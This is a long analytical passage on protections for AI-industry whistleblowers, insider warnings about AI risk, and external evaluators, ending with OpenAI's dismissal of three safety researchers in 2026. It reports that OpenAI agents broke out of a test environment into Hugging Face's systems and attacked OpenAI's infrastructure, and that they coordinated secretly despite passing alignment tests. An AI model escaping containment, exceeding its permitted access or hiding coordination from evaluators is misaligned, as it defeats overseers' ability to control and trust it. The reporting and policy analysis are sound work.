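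*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticises SB 53 overall but praises its internal reporting channel and notices to staff. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) objects that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection. "Illusion" is too strong, because SB 53 leaves in place the general whistleblower statute, which any employee can use to report a violation. But neither law protects an engineer who has no responsibility for safety and reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule.

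### The European rules

Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive, a 2019 law against retaliation, to people who report breaches of the Act. The Act imposes safety duties on companies that deploy models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, can waive those duties.

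*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for company staff, gives August 2026 as the date when the EU whistleblower directive starts to cover reports to the AI Office. The office was already taking reports through an online tool in January 2026. The protection applies to employees whose contracts come under EU law, so a researcher with an ordinary Californian contract would not normally be protected. The directive also protects former workers, self-employed contractors and, in limited circumstances, people who go public.

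OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act. The chapter bars them from retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from their models, if the person learned it through work for the company and reasonably believes it. This protection covers reports of dangers as well as breaches, and the person need not be an employee. The Commission's power to enforce the code also dates from August 2026. The code is a commitment to a regulator, and it is unclear whether a dismissed worker could sue over it. Meta declined to sign and has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

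### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S.1792, on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees, and current and former independent contractors, who report any of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security
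- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology

Workers could report concerns to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could ask a federal court for a jury trial if the department had not decided within 180 days. Workers who won their cases would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

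The bill sets no threshold like California's 50 casualties or $1 billion. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe when applying the same phrase to government employees. They give the example of an OpenAI model that escaped from a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any existing law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

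S.1792 does not cover disclosures to the press or watchdog groups. Bullock and Arnold defend this limit, arguing that a very broad law could let a disgruntled employee take trade secrets to a competitor. They also expect the bill would not protect warnings about highly speculative future harms. This is a serious limitation for AI safety researchers, whose worries often concern systems that nobody has built yet.

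AIWI wants the bill to protect public disclosure where other channels have failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. This narrow exception would leave little room for someone who simply wanted to help a competitor. Without it, the bill would not protect an employee who went public after regulators and Congress had ignored their reports. AIWI also wants judges to be able to intervene before a case is over, as they already can under SB 53.

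Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists no action on it after its referral to a committee on the day Grassley introduced it. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave it a better chance of a vote. The amendment does not appear to have become law either, and both proposals will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027.

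Other federal proposals could weaken the protection Californians already have. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also override them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Some federal drafts include their own whistleblower protections, so the effect on researchers would depend on which provisions ended up in the final law.

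New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as broadly similar to SB 53, with faster incident reporting and more detailed safety frameworks.

### A skipped safety test

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. Before 2026, failing to do so might have been legal. If a researcher at one of these companies in San Francisco now believes that managers released a model without a test the framework required, the researcher can report the violation without showing that the model endangered anyone.

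| Who reports the skipped test | California law | EU rules | S.1792, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at a large developer | SB 53 and the general statute apply | The directive applies if the contract is under EU law and the release broke the AI Act | Applies if the release broke federal law or the company neglected a substantial and specific danger |
| Engineer with no safety duties | Only the general statute applies | Same as for the researcher | Same as for the researcher |
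| Independent contractor | Neither law mentions contractors | The directive can cover self-employed people, and the code covers work done for a signatory | Same as for the researcher |
| Employee of a nonprofit that tests the model | The general statute stops the nonprofit from retaliating | The code may stop the AI company from retaliating | Stops the nonprofit from retaliating |

Whether the law protects a researcher who reports a skipped test depends on details that an employee could easily overlook. If the developer promised to run the test only in a blog post or an internal document, skipping it may not violate SB 53. A developer with revenue below $500 million has no duty to publish or follow a framework, so its researcher would have to point to a catastrophic danger or a false public statement about one. S.1792 would protect some people less than California does. It would not cover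 a report about the skipped test if skipping the test posed no substantial danger and broke no federal law.

The contractor is in the weakest position in California, even if they do the same work as an employee. Section 1102.5 applies to employers generally, so the nonprofit cannot lawfully dismiss its employee for reporting a crime or a breach of SB 53. But the AI company could stop giving the nonprofit access to its models, and a funder could decline to renew a grant. Both are serious threats to a small organisation, and Californian law does little about either.

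AI laws give staff at effective altruist charities even less protection. The general statute covers someone who reports that a Californian charity defrauded its donors, but probably not someone who reports that it lawfully exaggerates how much good it does.

### What 30 whistleblowers had in common

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what encouraged or discouraged past whistleblowers. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American support group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews and press reports to record 58 facts about each case.

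At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons, and at least 10 also had a grudge. Eight were motivated partly by money, although only 4 reported through a legal process that could have paid them. Between 17 and 20 suffered retaliation, and at least 13 harmed their careers. The ranges reflect missing information. At least 13 had worried about retaliation, and at least 12 had doubted that anyone would act on their report. At least 14 faced social pressure against speaking, which Beri and Baker expect to be a particular problem in AI because people in the industry know one another so well.

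Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 25 eventually reported outside it. Only 4 sought anonymity. All of them got it at first, but 2 later lost it.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample has a large bias. Every case became famous and every report had some effect, so the study cannot show what separates success from failure, or how many people saw wrongdoing and kept quiet. Famous whistleblowers are also less likely to be anonymous, and a case that managers settled quietly after an internal complaint would not be on the lists. The figures on motives may also be unreliable, because whistleblowers have good reason to present themselves as principled. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case.

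Their recommendations therefore rest partly on other evidence and on judgement. For instance, they want an AI whistleblower office to accept anonymous reports, even though few people in the sample asked for anonymity, and to advise people who are distressed or unsure whether they have reasonable cause. They cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems. This shows a need for support, but neither study tested whether advice leads more people to report. The case for advice is still strong in AI, because the researcher with the skipped test would have to work out which document contained the promise and how much revenue the company had.

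### Whether rewards uncover wrongdoing

The SEC runs the best-known reward programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Bullock and Arnold report that by mid-2025 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million each. According to Beri and Baker, the programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. These totals show that insiders bring the SEC valuable information, but some might have come forward without payment, and the SEC might have found some of the wrongdoing itself.

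Experiments can separate the effect of money from other influences on reporting. Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's 2023 review of such experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. Results were mixed on whether payment weakens people's moral reasons for reporting. The large American study that linked more internal reports to fewer fines and lawsuits is harder to interpret, because well-run companies may attract more reports.

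Rewards also bring in many useless tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Critics say its team of 30 to 50 people is far too small for the job. An AI office would receive fewer tips, but checking them could require scarce technical experts.

Neither SB 53 nor S.1792 offers whistleblowers a reward. Adopting the SEC's percentages in California would achieve little, because penalties are capped at $1 million per violation and a whistleblower could expect at most $300,000 for each one. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, about twice California's maximum fine for one violation. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a higher percentage than the SEC does, unless the fines are large enough to make up the difference.

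## Resignations, open letters and public testimony

SB 53 and the proposed federal law protect people who report to managers or the authorities, but not people who go to the public. Insiders at AI companies have spoken publicly anyway, by signing open letters, announcing why they resigned and testifying to legislators. Most of them still owe their former employers confidentiality, so the public tends to learn much more about how worried they are than about what they saw.

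### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, weeks after OpenAI's exit papers became public, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked his equity by refusing to sign the exit agreement, and William Saunders, a former safety researcher. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI.

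The letter argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have little obligation to tell anyone, which leaves their staff among the few people who can hold them to account. It asked companies to accept four principles:

- They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away pay that people had already earned.
- They would give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
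- They would let staff raise concerns in public too, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should try it first. They gave no examples of a dangerous product or a broken promise. This is hardly a fault, since they were asking for permission to give such examples, but readers had to take their word about the danger.

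OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to its new hotline and did not say whether it accepted the principles. Google declined to comment. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that the letter would let safety staff disclose secrets at their own discretion. He expected product teams to respond by keeping safety staff out of sensitive meetings.

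Achiam was right that the fourth principle has a weakness, because it lets the employee decide whether the other channels have failed. But without the principle, managers would decide, and they have more to lose from publication.

### Testimony to the Senate

That September, four former insiders testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman, said that the leading companies treat human-level AI as a serious goal, which she thought people outside the industry did not appreciate. She also asked Congress to clarify and extend whistleblower protections. The other witnesses included Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on AI ethics at Google, and David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta.

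Saunders told the senators that for long periods, weak security at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said that a company could plausibly build human-level AI in as little as three years.

The senators could have checked the fact by asking OpenAI for its security audits, but they could not check the forecast, because its three-year period does not end until September 2027. Whistleblowing ordinarily means disclosing checkable facts. A forecast can be just as sincere, but it is a warning based on judgement, so listeners have to decide how far to trust the person giving it.

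Lying to Congress is a crime, so testimony deserves more weight than a social media post. Legislators can also ask witnesses follow-up questions, which an open letter doesn't allow. But no company sent a witness to this hearing, so nobody was there to confirm or dispute what Saunders said about OpenAI's security.

### Resignations and a petition in 2026

Barrett (2026) reports in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers working on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within a week of each other in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that the world was in peril from several simultaneous crises, including AI. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and, in the New York Times, criticised its move into advertising. OpenAI had already announced the plan, so she could make her case without revealing anything confidential.

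In July, staff at several companies signed a petition called "pacing the frontier". Curi reports that its supporters include more than 1,000 employees. Σγούρδου (2026) probably describes the same petition in the HuffPost Greece article *«Δεν θέλω να συμμετάσχω σε αυτό»*, which reports that 1,000 AI researchers asked governments to coordinate internationally.

The petition had far more signatories than the 13 of 2024, and each faced less risk, because a company can't easily punish hundreds of researchers at once. But a text that has to suit 1,000 people at competing companies will not describe an incident at one of them, so the petition is good evidence that the worry is widespread but not of how any particular company behaved.

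### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, 27, who signed the statement, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. On 8 September he announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and can build its own successors. He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

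The posts drew more than 115 million views. Coxon's allegations were narrower than the exposé many readers took them for. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. In his view, researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop, and private companies should not be making this decision alone.

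In an interview the next day, Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). He was afraid that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also said that paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes felt excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead. In a television interview, he said that the big risks now came up in conversation at work about twice a week.

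Coxon based his warning on judgement and included a few observations about office life. He did not report any skipped tests or broken promises. If he had stayed at Anthropic and managers had punished him for it, he might have had no legal protection, because he had not alleged a violation and a pretraining researcher may not be a covered employee under SB 53.

### How colleagues and managers replied

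At least two people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Samuel Marks wrote that AI could cause human extinction within the next few years. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He said Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but disagreed about the company, which he believed was "trying its best". He also volunteered that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", which was more informative than anything in Coxon's posts. Because Hubinger is in charge of this research, his statement is close to a disclosure of fact, and most companies would not let a manager make it.

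Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the resignation, and noted that the company had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Four days after Coxon's posts, Dario Amodei published a letter calling for AI companies to slow down, which was the closest Anthropic's leadership came to a reply. In ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), Coxon called the letter "a substantial step" towards what he wanted. Altman and Elon Musk also said that development needed to slow.

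Amodei's letter, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, has almost the same title as the staff's July petition, so he took at least his wording from them. But he had other reasons to write it, because over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

### The reaction in Congress

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within three days. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Ted Lieu promoted an existing bill that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee. The Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress.

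The Republican leaders who controlled the timetable seemed in no hurry. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and many Democrats were already calling AI a task for the next Congress. A senior Democrat on one committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

At the end of September President Trump, who had called fears about AI a "hoax", signed an agreement with the AI companies. The agreement set out voluntary steps and largely left the companies to regulate themselves, according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026). Coxon had made AI a central topic in Washington for weeks, but the federal government imposed no new duty on his former employers.

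### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October all 51 members of the New York City Council held a joint hearing, their first since 2022, to consider ten AI bills. Coxon attended voluntarily, but the council had subpoenaed Kokotajlo and the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, who testified remotely. A subpoena can help witnesses because they can tell a former employer that the law required them to answer.

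| Witness | Facts he reported | Judgement he offered |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | AI now produces most of the companies' code, and people review it less carefully than they used to | Humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI, possibly ending in extinction |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI took days to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test | The industry is unusually likely to think it has solved a safety problem when it hasn't |
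| Alex Turner | Google signed a contract with the Pentagon while two policy executives were still reviewing limits he had proposed | The chance of an AI takeover is roughly one in three |

Turner's evidence was the strongest of the three because he described events he took part in. He testified that he had sent Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures, and that Hassabis passed them to Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter, who never finished evaluating them (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). Turner said the contract had no restrictions against "killer robots or mass spying". Hassabis, Dafoe and Larter could confirm or correct this account, and the contract itself could show what it restricts.

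Kokotajlo had left OpenAI two years before the Hugging Face incident and was relying on what the company had disclosed. He said the agents had "reasonable-looking scores" on alignment tests and had still coordinated in secret. If so, the tests failed to predict what the agents would do, which is more worrying than the break-in.

Coxon's remark about unchecked code was his most concrete since he resigned. He had spent the end of his time at Anthropic trying to "automate" his own job, so he was well placed to know. But he gave no figures and no example of an error that had gone undetected. An outside evaluator with access to the company's records could sample recent changes and count how many a person had reviewed.

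According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), Meta was the first to agree to attend the New York City Council hearing, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed after the council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that she could subpoena them. Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, stayed away despite a subpoena and that Menin planned to go to court over it.

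Menin asked each company to put a number on the worst case, and none did. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those was acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best".

A number would have been of little use to the council, because even the people who gave one were estimating different things. Coxon's figure was for losing control of AI, Turner's was for a takeover, and Hubinger's was for the death of everyone within ten years. Dwyer also said that OpenAI should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. That standard is more useful to councillors because they can ask to see the case for a particular model.

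Chen reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026) that Menin also invited other current and former employees to come forward, on the record or confidentially. One of her bills would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after a reported violation, which neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers. Menin's bill would not help someone like Coxon, who reported no violation.

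### Alarmism and self-interest

*AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called the worries "made up", and that Chinese authorities also dismissed them. Other sceptics suspect that the warnings are marketing, since customers and investors may conclude that a product is extremely powerful if the company's own staff say it could end the world. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, which made the suspicion more natural.

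This is a weak explanation of Coxon's own behaviour. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had accused it of the same recklessness. He gained fame, though he said he had not expected a big response.

The suspicion is more reasonable when applied to the companies. Deutscher reported in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) that the investor Azeem Azhar had proposed a test. If Anthropic truly believed in the danger, he wrote, the company should disclose it in the document it files before selling shares. The filing did warn of "existential risks to humanity", according to a headline in The Straits Times. This rules out the idea that Anthropic told the public one thing and investors another.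 It is only weak evidence of sincerity, because lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk so that shareholders cannot later complain that they were not warned.

Huang has interests too, since a slowdown would mean fewer chip sales. Motives are easy to find on both sides, so they don't settle anything. The anonymous Democrat's objection is better because it would apply even to a sincere witness. Working inside a company shows someone what its unreleased models can do and how carefully people check them, but it hasn't been proven to make anyone good at forecasting extinction. Insiders who want legislators to believe their forecasts would do well to present more of the facts behind them.

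### Whether staff changed company policy

Some of the clearest claims of influence come from OpenAI, where staff take some credit for Greg Brockman's cancelled political donation and the company's friendlier attitude to regulation. OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits.

OpenAI says its positions change as its technology advances. That fits the timing, because a laboratory has good reason to reconsider audits when its agents have just broken into another company's systems. OpenAI's explanation also overlaps with the employees' version more than either side admits, since executives learn what their models can do largely from researchers, who choose what to emphasise and how alarmed to sound.

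Everyone Curi quotes has a reason to tell the story a certain way. Employees like to think their protests worked, and OpenAI would not want to look as if its staff were in charge. A source close to the Trump administration, annoyed by the company's shifting positions, complained that researchers had "neutered" it. The most useful witness may be an OpenAI investor, who said that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep the best researchers. Other sources said instead that executives saw regulation coming as the public turned against AI and decided to shape the rules rather than fight them.

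Staff pressure probably had some effect, and probably more on Brockman's donation than on the bills, since advancing technology is a poor explanation for cancelling a donation that colleagues had been complaining about. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Turner failed at Google even with a detailed proposal and access to the chief executive. He had worked largely through internal channels, and Google could proceed without waiting for him.

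### Why some employees have leverage

The best AI researchers can make demands because companies badly want to hire them. In 2025, competition for talent pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A $200 million package would fund CEA's operations for about nine years at their 2025 level. When one of these researchers leaves, the company loses someone it can barely replace, possibly to a competitor. The researcher can easily find another job and often has enough money not to need one.

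Skilled people are scarce at the nonprofits too, but employers do not compete for them like this. Someone who leaves a small AI safety charity will probably apply to another that depends on the same funder, and their departure does not reduce the charity's income. Threatening to resign is therefore riskier for the employee than for the employer.

People who resign from charities also have a smaller audience. Rebecca Kagan had sat on the board of Effective Ventures' American charity, a far more senior position than Coxon's, and she explained her resignation in a short post on the EA Forum. Coxon was a little-known engineer four months into his job at Anthropic. His employer could replace him, so his influence came from public interest in the company, which a charity's former director cannot rely on.

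Researchers who threaten to leave can protect a chief executive they like as effectively as they can restrain one who worries them. OpenAI's staff used this threat in November 2023 to bring back Altman, defeating the directors who were trying to supervise him.

Public statements by employees also depend on their employers' tolerance. Hubinger and Marks could agree with Coxon in public because the leading companies let researchers post freely on X, where they boast about results and mock competitors. A company can withdraw this permission. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which showed that its tolerance had limits.

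## Outside evaluators and the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Korbak says the complaint against him concerned METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and studies how they misbehave. METR is the best-known external evaluator in the field. In principle, it can check the kind of claim that Coxon and other insiders could only ask people to believe. But it has no legal right to read a company's files. It sees only what the company agrees to show it, and it needs the company's staff to explain that material.

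### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI agents broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

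OpenAI had planned for two days at the end of July. It supplied about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. It had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion. In private reports, METR questioned how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts and what was missing. OpenAI then invited the team back twice in August and handed over a much broader set. By the end the team had about 1,300 transcripts and estimated that it had slightly more than 90% of the relevant activity. It had also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, whom it called forthcoming.

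METR took no fee, as is its standing policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It needed them because most of the transcripts were far too long for anyone to read in the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack, did much of the analysis. METR warned that the model often took on the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR noticed no deliberate deception by the model but could not rule it out. It is strange for an investigator to depend on such a model, but it was probably unavoidable with so much data and so few days.

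OpenAI could delete any non-public information from the published version. METR's private report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty of them. It also cut some context about how it had trained the main model. METR was free to describe the scope and terms of the visit. On the first page, METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

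OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR admitted in a footnote, as few investigators do, that it relies on good working relationships with companies and had worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. These worries affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. Readers also got far more, in the investigators' own words, than EV had released from the law firm's inquiry into FTX or OpenAI from the one into Altman's dismissal. But outsiders cannot compare the published text with the draft that OpenAI first saw.

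The narrow scope was a bigger problem than the redactions. OpenAI set the dates, and the investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation or its planned fixes. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and was not tasked with confirming its contents. METR could explain what the agents did and why, but not what managers had known beforehand or whether they had ignored anyone.

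METR had called on companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The root cause of an accident is often a decision somebody made under pressure, so a root cause investigation would have to cover managers as well as agents.

### How independent the evaluators are

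Refusing fees removes one obvious reason for METR to please a company, but METR still needs access. It would have little to publish about unreleased models if companies stopped inviting it.

The people are also closely connected. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. Balesni came to OpenAI from Apollo Research, a London evaluator that tests companies' models. Cotra spent years at Open Philanthropy, which has been a major funder of Redwood. In 2025 Korbak, Balesni, Wang, Barnes, Greenblatt and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the roughly 40 people who wrote a paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI systems.

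These connections have advantages. An investigator who knew nothing about AI agents would have learned very little in six days, and OpenAI's staff may have talked more openly to people they already respected. But an evaluator may go easy on friends, and METR's footnote shows that it felt some temptation to be lenient, at least towards companies that cooperate. A company may also suspect that its secrets are leaking through private conversations, and the dismissals suggest that OpenAI had this concern.

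Hidden funding does more damage than personal ties, as the research institute Epoch AI discovered. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished and very hard mathematics problems. Existing models solved about 2% of them. The following month OpenAI said that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement, in a revised version of its paper, that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

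In January 2025 a LessWrong user complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 launched, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch was keeping back a separate set of solutions so it could check results itself.

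When Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April, it scored about 10%. The gap has innocent explanations, because OpenAI had tested a different model on a different set of problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But Epoch had agreed to terms that kept contributors and the public from judging its independence when they first saw the score. METR avoided this mistake by securing in advance the right to describe its terms.

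### Ratings made from outside

Outside evaluators don't need permission to rate companies from published information. The Future of Life Institute scores companies' whistleblowing policies as part of its AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts also uses the institute's evidence to give each company letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability.

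The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so its choice of questions is not neutral, but the panel does the grading. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' risk management as a percentage and has also given them poor marks.

Raters can confirm that a policy exists, that it makes a particular promise, and sometimes that a company has publicly broken it, but not whether staff follow it at work. As with the whistleblowing scores, a company may therefore do well mainly by disclosing more.

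### A promise of outside audits

By September 2026 the AI companies were promising outside evaluators more access. Anthropic said that it would allow evaluators such as METR to verify its safety practices. On 12 September Altman called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. About two weeks later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and the AI companies. One of its four commitments was to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

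A promise to partner with an auditor leaves the important terms to a later contract, including who picks the auditor, which records it may read, whether staff may speak to it alone and who approves what it publishes. OpenAI had used outsiders in two very different ways after the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate OpenAI's key findings and identify improvements, while METR and Redwood made a third-party assessment and would publish their own report. A company might claim that either arrangement kept its promise, but only one like METR and Redwood's gives the public an account that the company did not write.

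OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang two days after Brockman signed the accord. Koch (2026), writing with Amber Scorah and Alex Turner, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, had just testified in New York. All three writers campaign for whistleblowers, and they did not wait to hear OpenAI's evidence. The timing is still awkward for OpenAI, although an investigation into the three employees had presumably begun before the accord existed.

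### The letter and the reply

In its first statement, OpenAI told reporters that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

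A week later the dismissed researchers answered with an open letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing TechCrunch, lists the recipients as the board's Safety and Security Committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. The researchers worried that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues. They urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors and to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models.

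The three have described quite different cases:

- Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation. He wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR, without giving details, and that "talking to METR" was part of the job.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI told him, he says, that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
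- Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error at OpenAI, and had reported it within minutes.

OpenAI replied on X the next morning. The table compares its position with theirs, drawing on the accounts above, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

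| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did they break the rules? | No. They dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required and shared nothing confidential | Yes. A "thorough investigation" found that they had violated clear policies |
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | Balesni believes it was for putting safety before the company's near-term interests | For a "significant breach of trust", not for safety concerns or speaking out |
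| What is the effect on other staff? | Former colleagues are afraid to speak and work as they used to | The work requires "a high degree of trust" |
| What supports this? | Short personal accounts | An internal investigation that OpenAI has not published |

### What remains unknown

In early October, Nolan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI had not named the outside organisation and that nobody knew exactly what information was at issue. Bloomberg had reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If that is right, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to be careful, because such details could help an attacker. The same details might also have been relevant to an investigation of how OpenAI's agents got out.

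Later in the month, Constantin (2026) gave more detail about the evidence in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Greenblatt, one of the three people METR had sent to OpenAI, were set to delete messages automatically.

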